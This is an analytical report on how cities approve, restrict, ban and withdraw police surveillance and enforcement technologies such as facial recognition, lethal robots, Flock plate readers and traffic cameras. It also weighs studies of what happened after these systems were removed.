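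Officials can reply that people make biased decisions too. Amsterdam went back to using caseworkers, whose decisions were biased against women and Dutch nationals, according to the city's analysis. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, is uneasy that stopping the pilot left this older bias in place. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, accepts that caseworkers discriminate and says the council has always complained about it.

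Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to Amsterdam, says the city won't use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again. But he also says perhaps it is "not yet" time to do so, which leaves room for a better model. Van der Vliet wanted the city to work on other problems, such as benefits that don't keep up with the cost of living.

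## Laws that require approval first, and bans on facial recognition

The audits in Los Angeles and Chicago came years after police started using the tools. Approval laws instead require elected officials to vote in public before police acquire or use a listed technology. Santa Clara County, California, passed the first of the current laws in 2016, and by 2021 about 25 American jurisdictions had one. Several cities went further and banned their own departments from using facial recognition.

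### How an approval law works

California's AB 481, signed in September 2021, requires police to get approval for equipment such as armoured vehicles, tear gas, drones and robots, whether they already own it or want to buy it. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Ordinance No. 257-22* (2022), which applied the law in that city, sets out the steps. The right-hand column shows how those steps worked for the city's ground robots, with the latest figures from the San Francisco Police Department's *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy 2025 Annual Report* (2026).

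| Step | What police or officials must do | San Francisco's robots |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | List each type of equipment, how many there are and what they cost | 17 robots |
| Use policy | State the permitted uses, rules, training and complaints procedure | A draft that allowed lethal use in extreme cases |
| Public notice | Post the policy online at least 30 days before the hearing | A committee had a version by July 2022 |
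| Hearing | Consider the policy in public | On the committee's agenda six times |
| Vote | Approve only if there is no reasonable alternative and the policy protects people's safety and rights | Approved, then changed a week later |
| Annual report | Publish uses, complaints, violations and costs, then hold a public meeting | Seven uses in 2025, all of small scouting robots, and no complaints |
| Remedy | Refuse to renew approval, or order changes, if police break the rules | Police reported no violations in 2025 |

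At the voting stage, police have to show that nothing else would keep officers and civilians as safe. The supervisors, San Francisco's city council, declared in one sentence of the ordinance that everything on the list met this seemingly strict test.

The laws differ most in their remedies. Fidler (2020), in *Fourteen Places Have Passed Local Surveillance Laws. Here's How They're Doing*, found that eight of the 14 local laws gave residents some right to sue. Only three banned nondisclosure agreements, which suppliers use to keep their tools from coming up in court. EFF argues that a good law also covers tools police bought before it passed, requires police to stop using any the council doesn't approve, and keeps emergency exemptions narrow.

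### San Francisco's vote on lethal robots

San Francisco police used their remote-controlled robots mainly for suspected bombs and hazardous materials. According to the *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022), the department had no plans to arm them with guns. It wanted the option of using robots carrying explosive charges to break into a building or incapacitate a violent suspect, and accepted that the charges could kill.

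The department had owned the robots for years without a policy on using them for force, until AB 481 required it to write one. The American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker organisation, lobbied against lethal use for months. According to its account in the ACLU of Northern California's *Lessons from San Francisco's Killer Robot Debate*, the earliest draft had no rules on how police could use the robots, which would have left lethal force available. A committee recommended the policy on 14 November 2022.

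The full board considered the policy on 29 November. According to the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Meeting Minutes* (2022), supervisors rejected an amendment from Hillary Ronen, who opposed the policy, by 6 votes to 5. They then required officers to try other options first, or conclude that these wouldn't work, and allowed only three senior officers to authorise lethal use. The policy passed 8–3 with those conditions.

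A city ordinance needs two votes, so opponents had a week between the first vote and the second. The first vote made national news, and on 5 December dozens of protesters gathered outside City Hall, joined by the three supervisors who had voted no. Police Magazine's *San Francisco Officials Change Mind, Prohibit Use of Deadly Force* (2022) reported that Gordon Mar, who had voted yes, said he had grown "increasingly uncomfortable" with the precedent for other cities.

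Accounts of the vote that followed differ. The ACLU's branch says the board banned lethal robots 8–3, while *San Francisco says actually, nevermind that plan to have killer robots* (2022), an Associated Press report in Fortune, says the vote was unanimous. The board's *Meeting Minutes* (2022) for 6 December and the voting record attached to the ordinance explain the difference.

| Date | Question | Result |
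|---|---|---|
| 29 November | Allow lethal use under conditions | 8–3 |
| 6 December | Replace that permission with a ban | 8–3 |
| 6 December | Pass the whole equipment policy, now including the ban | 11–0 |
| 6 December | Send a separate file on robots and drones back to committee | 11–0 |
| 13 December | Final passage of the equipment policy | 10–1 |

The ban therefore passed 8–3, and the unanimous vote was on the wider policy that contained it. The supervisors' first motion that day, which passed 6–5, only deleted the conditions they had added a week earlier. That would apparently have brought back the looser wording the police had proposed, and all 11 supervisors then voted to undo the mistake.

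Five supervisors had changed sides. Three of them (Mar, Connie Chan and Myrna Melgar) had supported Ronen's failed amendment the week before, so they probably had doubts already. The outcry may have mattered to them mostly because it made voting against the police safer. Some officials who still wanted to allow lethal use complained that nothing of substance had changed in a week. They were right about the robots, but the political situation had changed.

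The ban was also not final, because the board sent the subject back to committee and could still permit lethal use later. Across the bay in Oakland, police had wanted to arm robots with shotguns, but dropped the idea because of public opposition and chose pepper spray instead.

### How rarely officials say no

The seven Californian cities and counties that had local approval laws in January 2022 had permanently rejected one proposal between them, and none had ordered an agency to stop using equipment it already owned. This is the best count of refusals, and it comes from *Surveillance Ordinance Facts in California* (2022), a fact sheet written to persuade Portland, Oregon, to adopt such a law.

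Santa Clara County had submitted policies for more than 130 types of technology, and the other six places had averaged about ten policies each. Officials had refused about one in 190. The fact sheet presents this as reassurance that the laws don't obstruct the police. The police chief in Davis agreed that the council had "approved most of what we've asked for" and thought the real goal was disclosure.

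Approval often came with conditions. Oakland's police had been using cell-site simulators, which imitate a phone mast to locate people's phones, since 2006. The police first described the devices publicly in 2016, to the city's new Privacy Advisory Commission. The commission drafted a policy requiring a warrant for each use, and the council adopted it. When the public works department wanted cameras to catch people dumping rubbish, the commission agreed on condition that police couldn't see the footage, then drew up a list of violent crimes for which police could see it. In *Cities turn to privacy boards to rebuild trust* (Wray, 2022), Joe DeVries, the city's chief privacy officer, said the commission had approved almost everything it reviewed, with certain conditions.

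Some approval laws have barely operated. Of the 14 places Fidler studied, seven were overseeing surveillance and four were not. Two had laws too new to judge, and she couldn't verify the status of the last. The inactive places tended to be small and may not have bought any surveillance technology.

### Oakland's commission and the missing records

Oakland has one of the strongest approval laws in the United States. It grew out of a 2013 fight over the Domain Awareness Center, a plan to combine more than 700 cameras, license plate readers, gunshot detectors and facial recognition in one citywide system. After protests, the council limited the project to the port and airport, and in 2016 it created a privacy commission. The commission's nine volunteers review each technology and advise the council, which may approve it only if the benefits outweigh the costs and the rules for its use protect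 civil liberties.

The volunteers on Oakland's privacy commission depend on the police for their information. Brian Hofer, who has chaired the commission, asked in 2019 for records of how police used their license plate readers. The Oaklandside's *Lauded as a national model, some question whether Oakland's privacy commission is* (2021) reports that he was still waiting for many of them two years later. The department admitted keeping scans for two years, despite its own six-month limit, and carrying out no audits for 2016, 2017 or 2018. It had also given the FBI access that its policy didn't allow.

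In February 2021 the commission recommended suspending the readers for two years. A council committee instead told police to hand over the documents. Hofer sued the city that September under a clause in the approval law that lets anyone do so. DeVries blamed the dispute on misunderstandings and overstretched staff, not obstruction. Whatever the cause, police kept the readers despite having broken their own rules, while volunteers pursued the documents. Seattle, by comparison, had three full-time employees working on its surveillance law, and its privacy chief still called the work "a slog".

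Oakland's council has since overruled the privacy commission on a bigger issue, the police department's Flock camera system. Briefly's *Oakland privacy commission doesn't want Flock surveillance system expanded* reports that the commission voted 4–2 against a new policy that would have let police add private camera feeds to the system. The council later approved a Flock contract 7–1, after significant amendments, according to the Berkeley Police Accountability Board's *Police Accountability Board Recommendations to Council* (2026).

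Berkeley's board complained that it received the master contract for the city's Flock systems less than 27 hours before the meeting to review it. Police had requested drones, fixed cameras and private video feeds as separate items, to add to the license plate readers they already had. To the board's knowledge, nobody had assessed what the four could do together on one platform, such as spotting a plate and automatically sending a drone after the car. When a law only requires each tool to be reviewed separately, the reviews can miss these combined uses.

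### San Diego's backlog

San Diego passed its approval law in August 2022, after police had used video from "smart" streetlights that the city had installed to monitor traffic. The law gave departments a year to get approval for technologies they already used. There were more than 300 of these, and none had completed the process by July 2023. *San Diego extends deadline for surveillance technology review by three years* (Wray, 2023) reported that the council voted unanimously to extend the deadline to 2026. The council later narrowed the law. Courthouse News reported that the amendments exempted security cameras at public facilities and city staff on federal task forces from review.

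In December 2025 the council considered 54 police technologies in one evening and approved them all. It passed 52 unanimously, according to 10News. The streetlights passed 6–2 and the license plate readers 5–3. The meeting included nearly six hours of comment and debate, and most of the speakers on the plate readers opposed them.

The objections had some effect. The next day, council leaders LaCava and Lee (2025), in *Status of the Agreement between the City of San Diego and Ubicquia*, asked the police to look for other suppliers. They cited a shift in federal policy and residents' worries about Flock, the subcontractor that supplied the plate readers. But in April 2026, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the police had quietly signed a new technology deal with the company.

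### Detroit and the objection that became a preference

Detroit's police began using facial recognition in 2017, under a contract with the supplier DataWorks Plus that they had signed without public input or a council vote. They connected it to Project Green Light, a network of cameras at local businesses. Civil rights groups spent years asking the city to stop, but the council extended the contract in September 2020.

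Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, use this vote to explain why consultation so often changes nothing. They read 22 documents on Detroit, Oakland and a child welfare risk score in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, and coded how each described what the public had said. They argue that agencies record the kinds of comment that fit their forms, such as concerns about accuracy or data security, and that these forms have no place for the demand that the system not exist.

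In Detroit, the organiser Tawana Petty told the council that the city was using a racially biased technology against Black residents while mainly white cities were banning it. Council member James Tate replied, in effect, that victims of crime wanted every available tool. Pandey and Saxena think this reply reduced her objection to the system to a preference, which the council could judge less important than other people's.

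The general pattern is believable, but Detroit is weak evidence for it. The study relies on a local radio station's report of the exchange at the meeting. A reporter chose the quotations, so they can't show how the council's own records handled what Petty said. Tate may also have understood her and disagreed. Losing a vote is different from having an objection filtered out, and elected officials have to weigh residents' competing demands. The study is more persuasive about Allegheny, where the county's account of "community engagement" gives the number of meetings but names no affected family.

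Detroit's campaigners then turned to the rules for buying surveillance tools. In May 2021 the council unanimously passed an ordinance that requires a public report, a hearing and a council vote before agencies acquire new ones. According to the Tenth Amendment Center's *Detroit City Council Passes Ordinance to Create Oversight and Transparency* (2021), police must submit their policy at least 30 days before the hearing. But the ordinance lets police act without prior approval in "exigent circumstances". Petty objected that the police would define such circumstances themselves and that the council would approve extensions in closed session.

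A lawsuit did more to restrict the facial recognition that Detroit already had. In January 2020 police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he hadn't committed, after software matched his driving licence photograph to a blurry image from a shop camera. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) lists his case among those that achieved their aim. Under the 2024 settlement of his lawsuit, Detroit police can't arrest someone based solely on a facial recognition match.

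Pandey and Saxena credit Oakland with partly escaping the pattern. Its council must by law hear from the commission before approving a tool, the commission is independent of the police, the city has to justify the technology, and police have to report every year. These conditions are sensible, but Oakland's missing audits show that someone also needs the time and legal power to enforce them.

### Bans on facial recognition

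In May 2019, San Francisco became the first large American city to ban its own departments from using facial recognition, in the same ordinance that created its local approval process. Somerville, Massachusetts, followed in June, Oakland in July, Berkeley in October and Boston in June 2020. In September 2020, Portland, Oregon, went furthest, banning the use of facial recognition by city agencies and by private businesses in places open to the public. By the end of 2021, about two dozen state and local governments had restricted the technology, though several later weakened their rules.

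Campaigners objected to facial recognition because tests had found that many systems made more mistakes with women and people with darker skin. They also objected that an accurate system would let police use a recording to identify everyone at a protest or outside a clinic.

These bans were easier to pass because they took little away from anyone. According to the Californian fact sheet, those in San Francisco, Oakland and Berkeley were pre-emptive, with no proposal to use the technology. Police there had no current programme, so they couldn't defend one by listing the cases it had solved. Detroit's police had a programme and a list of solved cases, and the city's council renewed the contract in the same year that Boston passed its ban.

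Pittsburgh is a partial exception. As Johnson and colleagues describe, its council restricted facial recognition and predictive policing together after student activists criticised the Carnegie Mellon pilot, although the pilot had already ended when the council acted.

### The companies that stopped selling

In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, three large technology companies withdrew from the police market for facial recognition within four days. IBM said it would no longer offer general-purpose facial recognition. Amazon put a one-year pause on American police use of its product, Rekognition, and in 2021 extended the pause indefinitely. Microsoft said it wouldn't sell facial recognition to American police departments until a national law governed it.

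The companies made these decisions voluntarily and could reverse them. The pauses also had little effect on supply, because none of the three companies dominated the police market. Clearview AI, which had built a search engine from billions of photographs copied from the internet, kept selling to police, as did specialists such as NEC and DataWorks Plus. Detroit renewed its DataWorks contract three months after the announcements. The pauses probably mattered more as an argument for regulation, since a council member could now say that even Amazon thought the technology needed rules.

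### Europe's limits on live use

The European Union's AI Act, a law on artificial intelligence that covers all its member states, takes a middle course between a ban and a vote on each purchase. Since February 2025 it has prohibited police from using live facial recognition in public places, with three exceptions:

- searching for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people
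- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- finding a suspect in one of a list of serious crimes, such as murder, rape or armed robbery, that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years

Police could therefore scan the crowd at a railway station for a murder suspect, but not for a shoplifter. They would still need a national law that allows it, an assessment of the effects on people's rights, and permission from a judge or an independent authority. In an emergency they can start without permission, but must request it within 24 hours. If it is refused, they must stop and delete the data.

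These rules are much stricter than Britain's after *Bridges*, where police mainly needed better policies. The Act's biggest gap is recorded footage. Police who film a demonstration and run the faces through software the next day face lighter rules because they aren't using it live. The exceptions also give governments a reason to install the equipment in advance. A force can't search a station for a kidnapped child at an hour's notice unless suitable cameras and software are already in place, and once they are installed, only the rules prevent wider use.

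### What police stand to lose

The strongest police argument for facial recognition is that it can identify someone when officers have a photograph but no name. In 2018 a man who had just shot five people dead at a newspaper office in Annapolis, Maryland, refused to identify himself. Police identified him by comparing his photograph with a state database. A complete ban rules out this kind of search as well as the scanning of crowds. Police also say that a match is only a lead that officers must check. Williams's arrest is a reason to make that check a legal requirement, but not obviously a reason to forbid the search.

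San Diego's police made a similar case for their license plate readers. They said the network had helped with about 600 investigations and led to more than 400 arrests, according to Particle.news' *San Diego Council Keeps License-Plate Reader Network Under Tighter Rules*. Axios' *San Diego approves continued license plate reader use* (2025) reports that the department considers itself understaffed. If council members vote against such a tool, the police will probably bring up that vote when a murder goes unsolved.

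The case for lethal robots was weaker. San Francisco's police chief wanted them as a last resort against mass violence, and the department cited the 2017 massacre in Las Vegas. The Quaker campaigners say questioning made clear that a robot wouldn't have been a safe or effective response there. Robots can still spare officers from walking into gunfire, and the city kept its robots for scouting and bomb disposal.

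### A barrier or an opportunity

Approval laws rarely lead to refusals. California's seven local laws had produced one permanent rejection in more than five years, and San Diego approved all 54 police technologies in one evening. The count of refusals somewhat understates the laws' effect, because a department that expects to lose may never ask. For example, Oakland's shotgun robots don't count as a refusal because police dropped the plan themselves. Nobody has a list of the other tools that police decided not to propose.

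The laws are better at giving opponents information and the date of a vote. Without AB 481, San Francisco's supervisors would probably never have debated lethal robots, and the public would have learned of the policy only when police used it. But the law's ordinary steps weren't enough to stop the policy, which drew little public attention during months of committee meetings. The board approved it in a first vote, and opponents defeated it only because that vote made headlines and the board had to vote again.

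The Quaker group found that across California, in conservative and liberal areas alike, elected officials rarely limited police equipment unless residents organised against it. San Francisco's Board of Supervisors reviews the whole inventory every year and renewed it 11–0 in July 2025, according to its *Resolution No. 368-25* (2025).

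## What happens after a system is withdrawn

Withdrawn systems often come back, although Johnson and colleagues call the last phase of a successful campaign against an algorithm its "death". A new mayor may buy the system again, police may get the same data from someone else, or the supplier may leave its equipment in place. When a system is permanently removed, any benefits it had are lost too, and few governments check how large those benefits were.

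### Bans that officials and voters loosened

In 2021 Virginia barred local police from using facial recognition unless the legislature expressly allowed it, which it did a year later. Police had lobbied for the change, and Republicans had meanwhile won the governorship and the lower house, although a Democrat sponsored the bill. From July 2022 police could try to identify a suspect from a photograph, provided the software had scored at least 98 percent accuracy across demographic groups in federal tests. They couldn't use it to track people live in public, or rely on a match to get a warrant. These rules were looser than the ban but stricter than what came before it, when detectives in Norfolk had tried out Clearview AI without telling the public.

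New Orleans banned facial recognition in December 2020. In July 2022 its council voted 4–2 to let police use it to investigate violent crimes. Homicides had risen sharply, and the mayor and police chief argued that a short-staffed department needed the help. Politico reported in 2023 that nine of the first 15 searches found no match, and three of the six matches were wrong.

New Orleans police were also getting a much more powerful form of facial recognition from outside the department. Project NOLA, a private nonprofit, ran it live on its own cameras around the city and sent alerts to officers' phones, according to a 2025 Washington Post investigation. The council had allowed searches for particular suspects, not continuous scanning of everyone who walked past. The police superintendent paused the alerts shortly before the story appeared, about two years after they began.

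San Francisco voters loosened the city's approval law in March 2024, when about 54 percent supported Proposition E. It lets police use a new surveillance technology for a year before the Board of Supervisors has to approve a policy for it. Mayor London Breed put the proposition on the ballot while seeking re-election amid anger about car break-ins and shoplifting. The supervisors can still refuse approval after the year, but by then police will have a list of cases the technology helped solve, as Detroit's police did when their council renewed facial recognition.

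New York's robot dog returned because the city changed mayors. The police department had leased the robot, which it called Digidog, from Boston Dynamics. Residents who saw it at a public housing building in the spring of 2021 objected to the surveillance and the expense, and the department ended the $94,000 lease early. Mayor Bill de Blasio's spokesman called the robot creepy. In April 2023 his successor Eric Adams, a former police captain, announced that the city was buying two for about $750,000. Adams said that the city had backed down because a few loud people opposed the robot, and that he didn't operate that way. The department promised to use the robots only in dangerous situations, such as hostage-takings. Adams could buy them without repealing any rule because the city had ended the lease in 2021 without banning future robots.

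Crime was the main argument for loosening the limits in New Orleans and San Francisco, which had both passed them when crime was a less pressing political issue. When a council bans a tool its police don't use, its commitment is tested only when murders rise and the police chief says the tool would help. But these cases drew attention because the limits were loosened, so they can't show how often bans fail.

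Sometimes the technology comes back with changes that address part of the original complaint. In 2011 Los Angeles gave up its red-light cameras, which carried $480 tickets. In 2023 California authorised trials of speed cameras in six cities, including Los Angeles, with fines that start at $50 and are lower for poorer drivers.

### Getting the same data elsewhere

A city that cancels its contract because it distrusts Flock can still buy plate readers from Motorola or Axon. The Institute for Justice doesn't count such switches, but its database records some cities' refusals to switch. In September 2026 the council in Englewood, Colorado, unanimously cancelled its Flock contract and also rejected a proposal to install Axon cameras instead. Albany, California, voted against Motorola readers three days before its Flock contract expired, and Princeton, Texas, dropped both companies in one vote.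 These councils rejected plate readers in general, so a supplier with better safeguards will find it harder to win them back than to win back Pflugerville, whose mayor remained open to such a supplier.

Police can also get help from neighbouring agencies that still have plate readers. The council in El Cerrito, California, voted 3–2 not to renew its contract for 40 Flock cameras. Two days after the last cameras came down in August 2026, someone shot a man dead at an intersection where two of them had stood. *What Happened When Flock Cameras Went Dark*, an article by Stoll on the conservative site The Daily Wire, reports that a resident's home camera had filmed the car but not a readable plate. Police identified the car through a nearby agency whose plate readers were still running.

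Flock cameras remain in Austin, Texas, more than a year after the city let its contract lapse. KUT (2026), the local public radio station, found them at shopping malls, homeowner associations and big-box stores, and the state police have their own cameras on state roads through the city. City police no longer have direct access to Flock's searchable database, but the state police share some data with them in joint investigations, case by case.

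This substitution is far from complete. An Austin detective who needs state data has to ask another agency about a particular case, which is roughly what many critics wanted the rules to require. An officer who wants to track a former girlfriend can no longer just type in her plate. But the cameras still record everyone, so leaving the contract has changed less than people who object to the recording itself had hoped.

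Some data may also remain after the contract ends. The Berkeley Police Accountability Board warned the city council that Flock's master agreement gave the company a permanent licence to keep anonymised data derived from the city's records. If another company bought Flock, Berkeley's scans and video would pass to the buyer without the city's consent. South Windsor, Connecticut, voted in October 2026 to remove its cameras and purge their data.

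### Cameras left on the poles

Flock owns the cameras it rents out, so a city that ends its contract usually has to wait for the company to collect them. *Surprise residents question why Flock cameras remain up more than a month* (Kristianto, 2026) reported that many cameras were still standing in Surprise, Arizona, more than a month after the city had told Flock to remove them. Passers-by can't tell whether a camera left on its pole is switched off, and sometimes the police can't either. Dayton, Ohio, put black bin bags over its cameras partly because police weren't sure whether they were still active, according to 404 Media's *Cities Are Covering Flock Cameras With Trash Bags*.

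The best evidence that a camera kept recording comes from Eugene, Oregon, where officials ordered Flock to turn off all 57 of the city's cameras in October 2025. The Record reported that at least one was still on weeks later, and that online data showed plates captured from nearly 8,500 vehicles in the previous 30 days. The police chief said this called the supplier into question, though he still supported plate readers. In Verona, Wisconsin, the mayor said he was "100% certain" that cameras were still working after the contract ended. Emails in 404 Media's *Flock objects to our removing their equipment* include a Flock work order that scheduled the cameras for maintenance instead of removal.

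Cambridge, Massachusetts, deactivated and removed 16 Flock cameras in late October 2025. A month later, the company's technicians installed two more because nobody had cancelled an old work order. The city then terminated its contract, calling the installation a "material breach of our trust and the agreement" (City of Cambridge, 2025).

Something similar happened the next year in Grass Valley, California. The police chief announced on 11 August 2026 that the city would stop using plate readers, and his officers took the cameras down themselves. Residents then saw a crew putting some back. According to CBS News' *Grass Valley police remove Flock cameras again after unexpected reinstallations*, Flock said it hadn't finished processing the cancellation, so its maintenance system detected that the cameras were offline, treated this as a fault and automatically ordered replacements.

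The same error may explain what happened in Plymouth, Minnesota. The council voted on 22 September 2026 to end its contract with Flock. The next morning, police suspended their Flock accounts and sent a formal cancellation. *My City Canceled Flock's Contract* (Feder, 2026) reports that the police chief had staff unplug the cameras because he had heard nothing from the company's head office for more than a week. On 4 November, according to *Flock Just Replaced a Camera My City Banned and Unplugged* (Feder, 2026), a contractor was on a ladder replacing one of them "because it is broken". The chief hadn't known about the replacement and sent staff to the site.

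Feder has a personal stake because Plymouth police had wrongly stopped him and his wife after using Flock to track their car for days. He saw and photographed the contractor at work, but didn't establish that the new camera recorded anyone. An automated repair order is a more likely explanation than a decision to defy the city. It is still a poor excuse in November 2026, because Flock had known since Cambridge that its work orders could override a shut-off.

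A city can protect itself by writing a removal deadline into the contract and cutting the power as soon as the contract ends. Syracuse, New York, told Flock in March 2026 to comply with a new ordinance, and in April to remove its equipment. Central Current's *Syracuse police moved to unplug Flock Safety scanners* reports that police moved to unplug the license plate readers only after a local news site asked whether the devices were still scanning plates.

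### Two studies of switching off red-light cameras

Red-light cameras offer the best evidence on whether removing an enforcement system does harm, because police record crashes whether or not a camera is there. Two careful studies reached different conclusions.

*Effects of turning on and off red light cameras on fatal crashes* (Hu and Cicchino, 2017), by two researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), compares 14 large American cities that switched their cameras off between 2010 and 2014 with 29 cities in the same regions that kept them. After allowing for unemployment and population density, the study found that fatal red-light crashes were 30 percent more common than they would have been with the cameras on, and all fatal crashes at intersections with traffic lights were 16 percent more common. IIHS's *Turning off red light cameras costs lives, new research shows*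 (2016) equates the 16 percent increase with 63 extra deaths.

*Criminal Deterrence when there are Offsetting Risks* (Gallagher and Fisher, 2017) studied Houston, whose voters narrowly banned red-light cameras in 2010. It used twelve years of police crash records to compare intersections that lost cameras with similar ones that had never had them. After the city turned the cameras off, angle crashes, in which one car typically hits the side of another, rose by 26 percent, but all other crashes fell by 18 percent, and the total barely changed.

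| | Hu and Cicchino | Gallagher and Fisher |
|---|---|---|
| Places | 14 cities that switched off, 29 that didn't | Houston intersections with and without cameras |
| Outcome | Fatal crashes per resident, citywide | All recorded crashes within 200 feet of the intersection |
| Change after removal | Fatal red-light crashes up 30%, all fatal crashes at traffic lights up 16% | Total crashes down 3%, which could be chance |
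| Main weakness | Smaller and uncertain effect when all 19 switch-off cities are included | Too few deaths to detect a change |

Houston's result makes sense given the choice drivers face at a yellow light, which is to brake or keep going. A camera makes a ticket almost certain if a driver misjudges the light, so she is more likely to brake hard, and the car behind may hit her. Cameras also prevent fewer collisions than the number of tickets suggests, because most drivers who run a red light do so just after it changes, before the cross traffic has started to move.

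The rise in angle crashes and the fall in other crashes nearly cancel out because angle crashes are the smaller group. Before Houston had cameras, they made up about 32 of every 100 crashes at the intersections in the study. A 26 percent rise brings those 32 to 40, and an 18 percent fall brings the other 68 to 56. The total falls from 100 to 96, close to the study's estimate.

Angle crashes are more dangerous, though. In Houston they were about twice as likely as other intersection crashes to cause an incapacitating injury. Removing cameras could therefore increase deaths without changing the number of crashes, as Hu and Cicchino's figures would suggest. Gallagher and Fisher found no sign of more injuries after the removal, but they couldn't conclude much about deaths, because only about two people a year died at the camera intersections both before and after. A 16 percent rise would mean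 one more death every three years, too few for a four-year study of one city to distinguish from chance.

Gallagher and Fisher's study has the stronger design. Houston voters decided when the cameras were turned off, against police advice, so the timing was unrelated to crashes. Cities usually install cameras after a year with many crashes, and crashes tend to fall after such a year anyway. San Antonio never had red-light cameras, yet its 66 most dangerous intersections in 2003 had about half as many crashes by 2010. If the city had installed cameras there, a simple before-and-after comparison would have attributed that drop to them.

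Hu and Cicchino avoided that problem by comparing cities with each other, but their 30 percent estimate should be treated with caution. They left out five cities that switched off their cameras in 2005–08, because the recession that followed might have distorted the results. That was reasonable, but including those cities reduces the increase to 18 percent, which could be due to chance. The size of the citywide effect is also surprising. Houston's cameras covered at most 7 percent of its major intersections. If other cities were similar, a 16 percent rise in fatal crashes at all traffic lights means either that crashes at the former camera sites rose enormously or that drivers became less careful everywhere. IIHS, which the Portland Press Herald notes is funded by car insurers, suggests that cameras make drivers more cautious in general. If so, Gallagher and Fisher would have missed part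 of the harm, because crashes would also have risen at the intersections they used for comparison.

The studies suggest that red-light cameras prevent some severe crashes but cause a larger number of milder ones. Removing them probably leads to a few more deaths across many cities, though fewer than the 30 percent figure implies, and doesn't noticeably change how many people crash. Whether removal is a bad decision also depends on how much the cameras cost. Gallagher and Fisher estimate that each Houston camera cost almost $90,000 a year, and they also count the time drivers spent at lights they would otherwise have gone through. Their central estimate is that the programme left the city worse off, but their figures are imprecise enough that it could have left the city better off.

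According to Morel's *You don't have to put on the red-light cameras* (2020), Gallagher thinks cameras could work at intersections that have many side-on collisions year after year, though he would rather redesign intersections, for example as roundabouts. The trade-off may also have improved since Houston voted. IIHS's *Autobrake slashes rear-end crash risk associated with red light safety cameras* reports that cars that brake automatically have far fewer of the rear-end crashes that cancelled out Houston's gains. The number of American communities using the cameras has fallen from 533 in 2012 to 343, so most of those that gave them up relied on evidence from older cars.

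### Speeding after Ontario's ban

Speed cameras have little or no such trade-off. SickKids' *Automated speed enforcement significantly reduces speeding in Toronto school zones* describes a study that found speeding fell 45 percent with cameras. Researchers from the children's hospital and Toronto Metropolitan University measured speeds at sites where the city placed mobile cameras. The City of Toronto reported that in 40 km/h zones, the share of drivers over the limit fell from 51 to 30 percent while a camera was there. The worst speeding fell most. Parachute's *Q&A with Dr. Linda Rothman on Automated Speed Enforcement (ASE) in Toronto* (2025) gives a drop of 83 to 87 percent in drivers going more than 15 or 20 km/h over the limit.

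After the province banned speed cameras in November 2025, Toronto staff carried out three-day speed counts at 104 former camera sites and compared them with the cameras' own records. The City of Toronto's *Supplemental Report on the Safety Impacts of the Cancellation* (2026) found that the speed 85 percent of drivers stay within had risen by an average of 4.8 km/h. Other cities measured different things but found changes in the same direction.

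| City | Measure | With cameras | After the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toronto | Drivers at least 11 km/h over the limit | 2.0% | 8.1% |
| Guelph | Drivers at least 15 km/h over | 2.2% | 7.2% |
| Ottawa | Drivers within the limit | 87% | 41% |
| Brampton | Vehicles over an 11 km/h threshold | 31,581 | 71,258 |

The Guelph figures come from Insurance Business' *Is Doug Ford driving up car insurance premiums?*, the Ottawa figures from Helmer's *Ottawa speed cameras are gone, and now speeders are back* (2026), and the Brampton figures from The Pointer's *Feeling the need for speed* (2026). Brampton's change happened within a week. Drivers had evidently been slowing down for the cameras without forming a lasting habit.

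None of these cities had a comparison group of streets that kept their cameras, because the province removed them all at once. The Toronto evidence is still convincing, since speeds fell when cameras were installed and rose at 101 of 104 sites after they were removed. CP24's *Drivers speeding well above posted limit has surged nearly 400 per cent* (2026) is correct about drivers going at least 16 km/h over the limit, but their share of traffic rose only from 0.6 percent to 2.9 percent. Most people in Toronto's former camera zones still drive at or only slightly above the limit.

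It is much less clear whether more people have died. Toronto had 25 fatal collisions in the six months from December 2025, the same number as in those months of 2021–22, when the programme was running and the collisions killed 27 people. The three years in between had 17, 21 and 16. CP24's comparison includes those three years but leaves out 2021–22, which is itself an imperfect comparison because the city had only 50 cameras then and 150 by 2025. Only two of the 25 recent collisions happened within 100 metres of a former camera. City staff rightly said they would need more time to judge, but faster traffic beside schools is harmful even before its effect on deaths is known.

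Cities also lost the revenue from fines. Toronto's council asked the province to take over the cost of crossing guards ($31.2 million) and traffic police ($3.9 million). In Ottawa, a staff proposal listed by OttWatch (2026) would cut this year's road safety construction budget by $7.5 million. The transport minister responds that nobody can speed over a speed bump. If the province funds enough of them, the rise in speeding may be temporary. Toronto could test this by repeating its counts at the same 104 sites.

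### Crime after the sensors and plate readers go

The evidence on crime is much thinner. Stoll adds two more cases to the shooting in El Cerrito. In Framingham, Massachusetts, a hit-and-run driver killed a man months after the city ended its contract, and police had only a description of the vehicle. In Houston, vandals had cut down three cameras that might have identified a man who tried to lure a child into his car.

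These are losses if the cameras would have caught the drivers. But police also fail to solve many crimes in cities that have plate readers, so an article that collects unsolved cases from cities without them can't show whether the cameras make a difference. Framingham's records are better evidence of what it gave up. Police cited Flock in more than 200 reports over four years, or about one a week, though a citation doesn't mean the case depended on it. A city could estimate the effect of removal by comparing the share of car thefts and hit-and-runs its police solved in the year before and the year after with the same figures for neighbours that kept their cameras.

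Chicago switched off ShotSpotter in September 2024, despite supporters' warnings that people would die as a result. In 2025, the first full year without it, the city recorded a little over 400 homicides, its lowest total since the 1960s and more than a quarter below 2024. The drop rules out a disaster but doesn't show that the sensors were useless, because homicides also fell steeply in other American cities, and Chicago's shootings might have fallen further with ShotSpotter.

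A fairer test would compare the 12 Chicago police districts that had sensors with the ten that didn't. If the system saved lives, the share of shooting victims who died should have risen in the 12 relative to the other ten after September 2024. The comparison would be imperfect because the city had put the sensors where shootings were most common, but it would remove the effect of the national decline.

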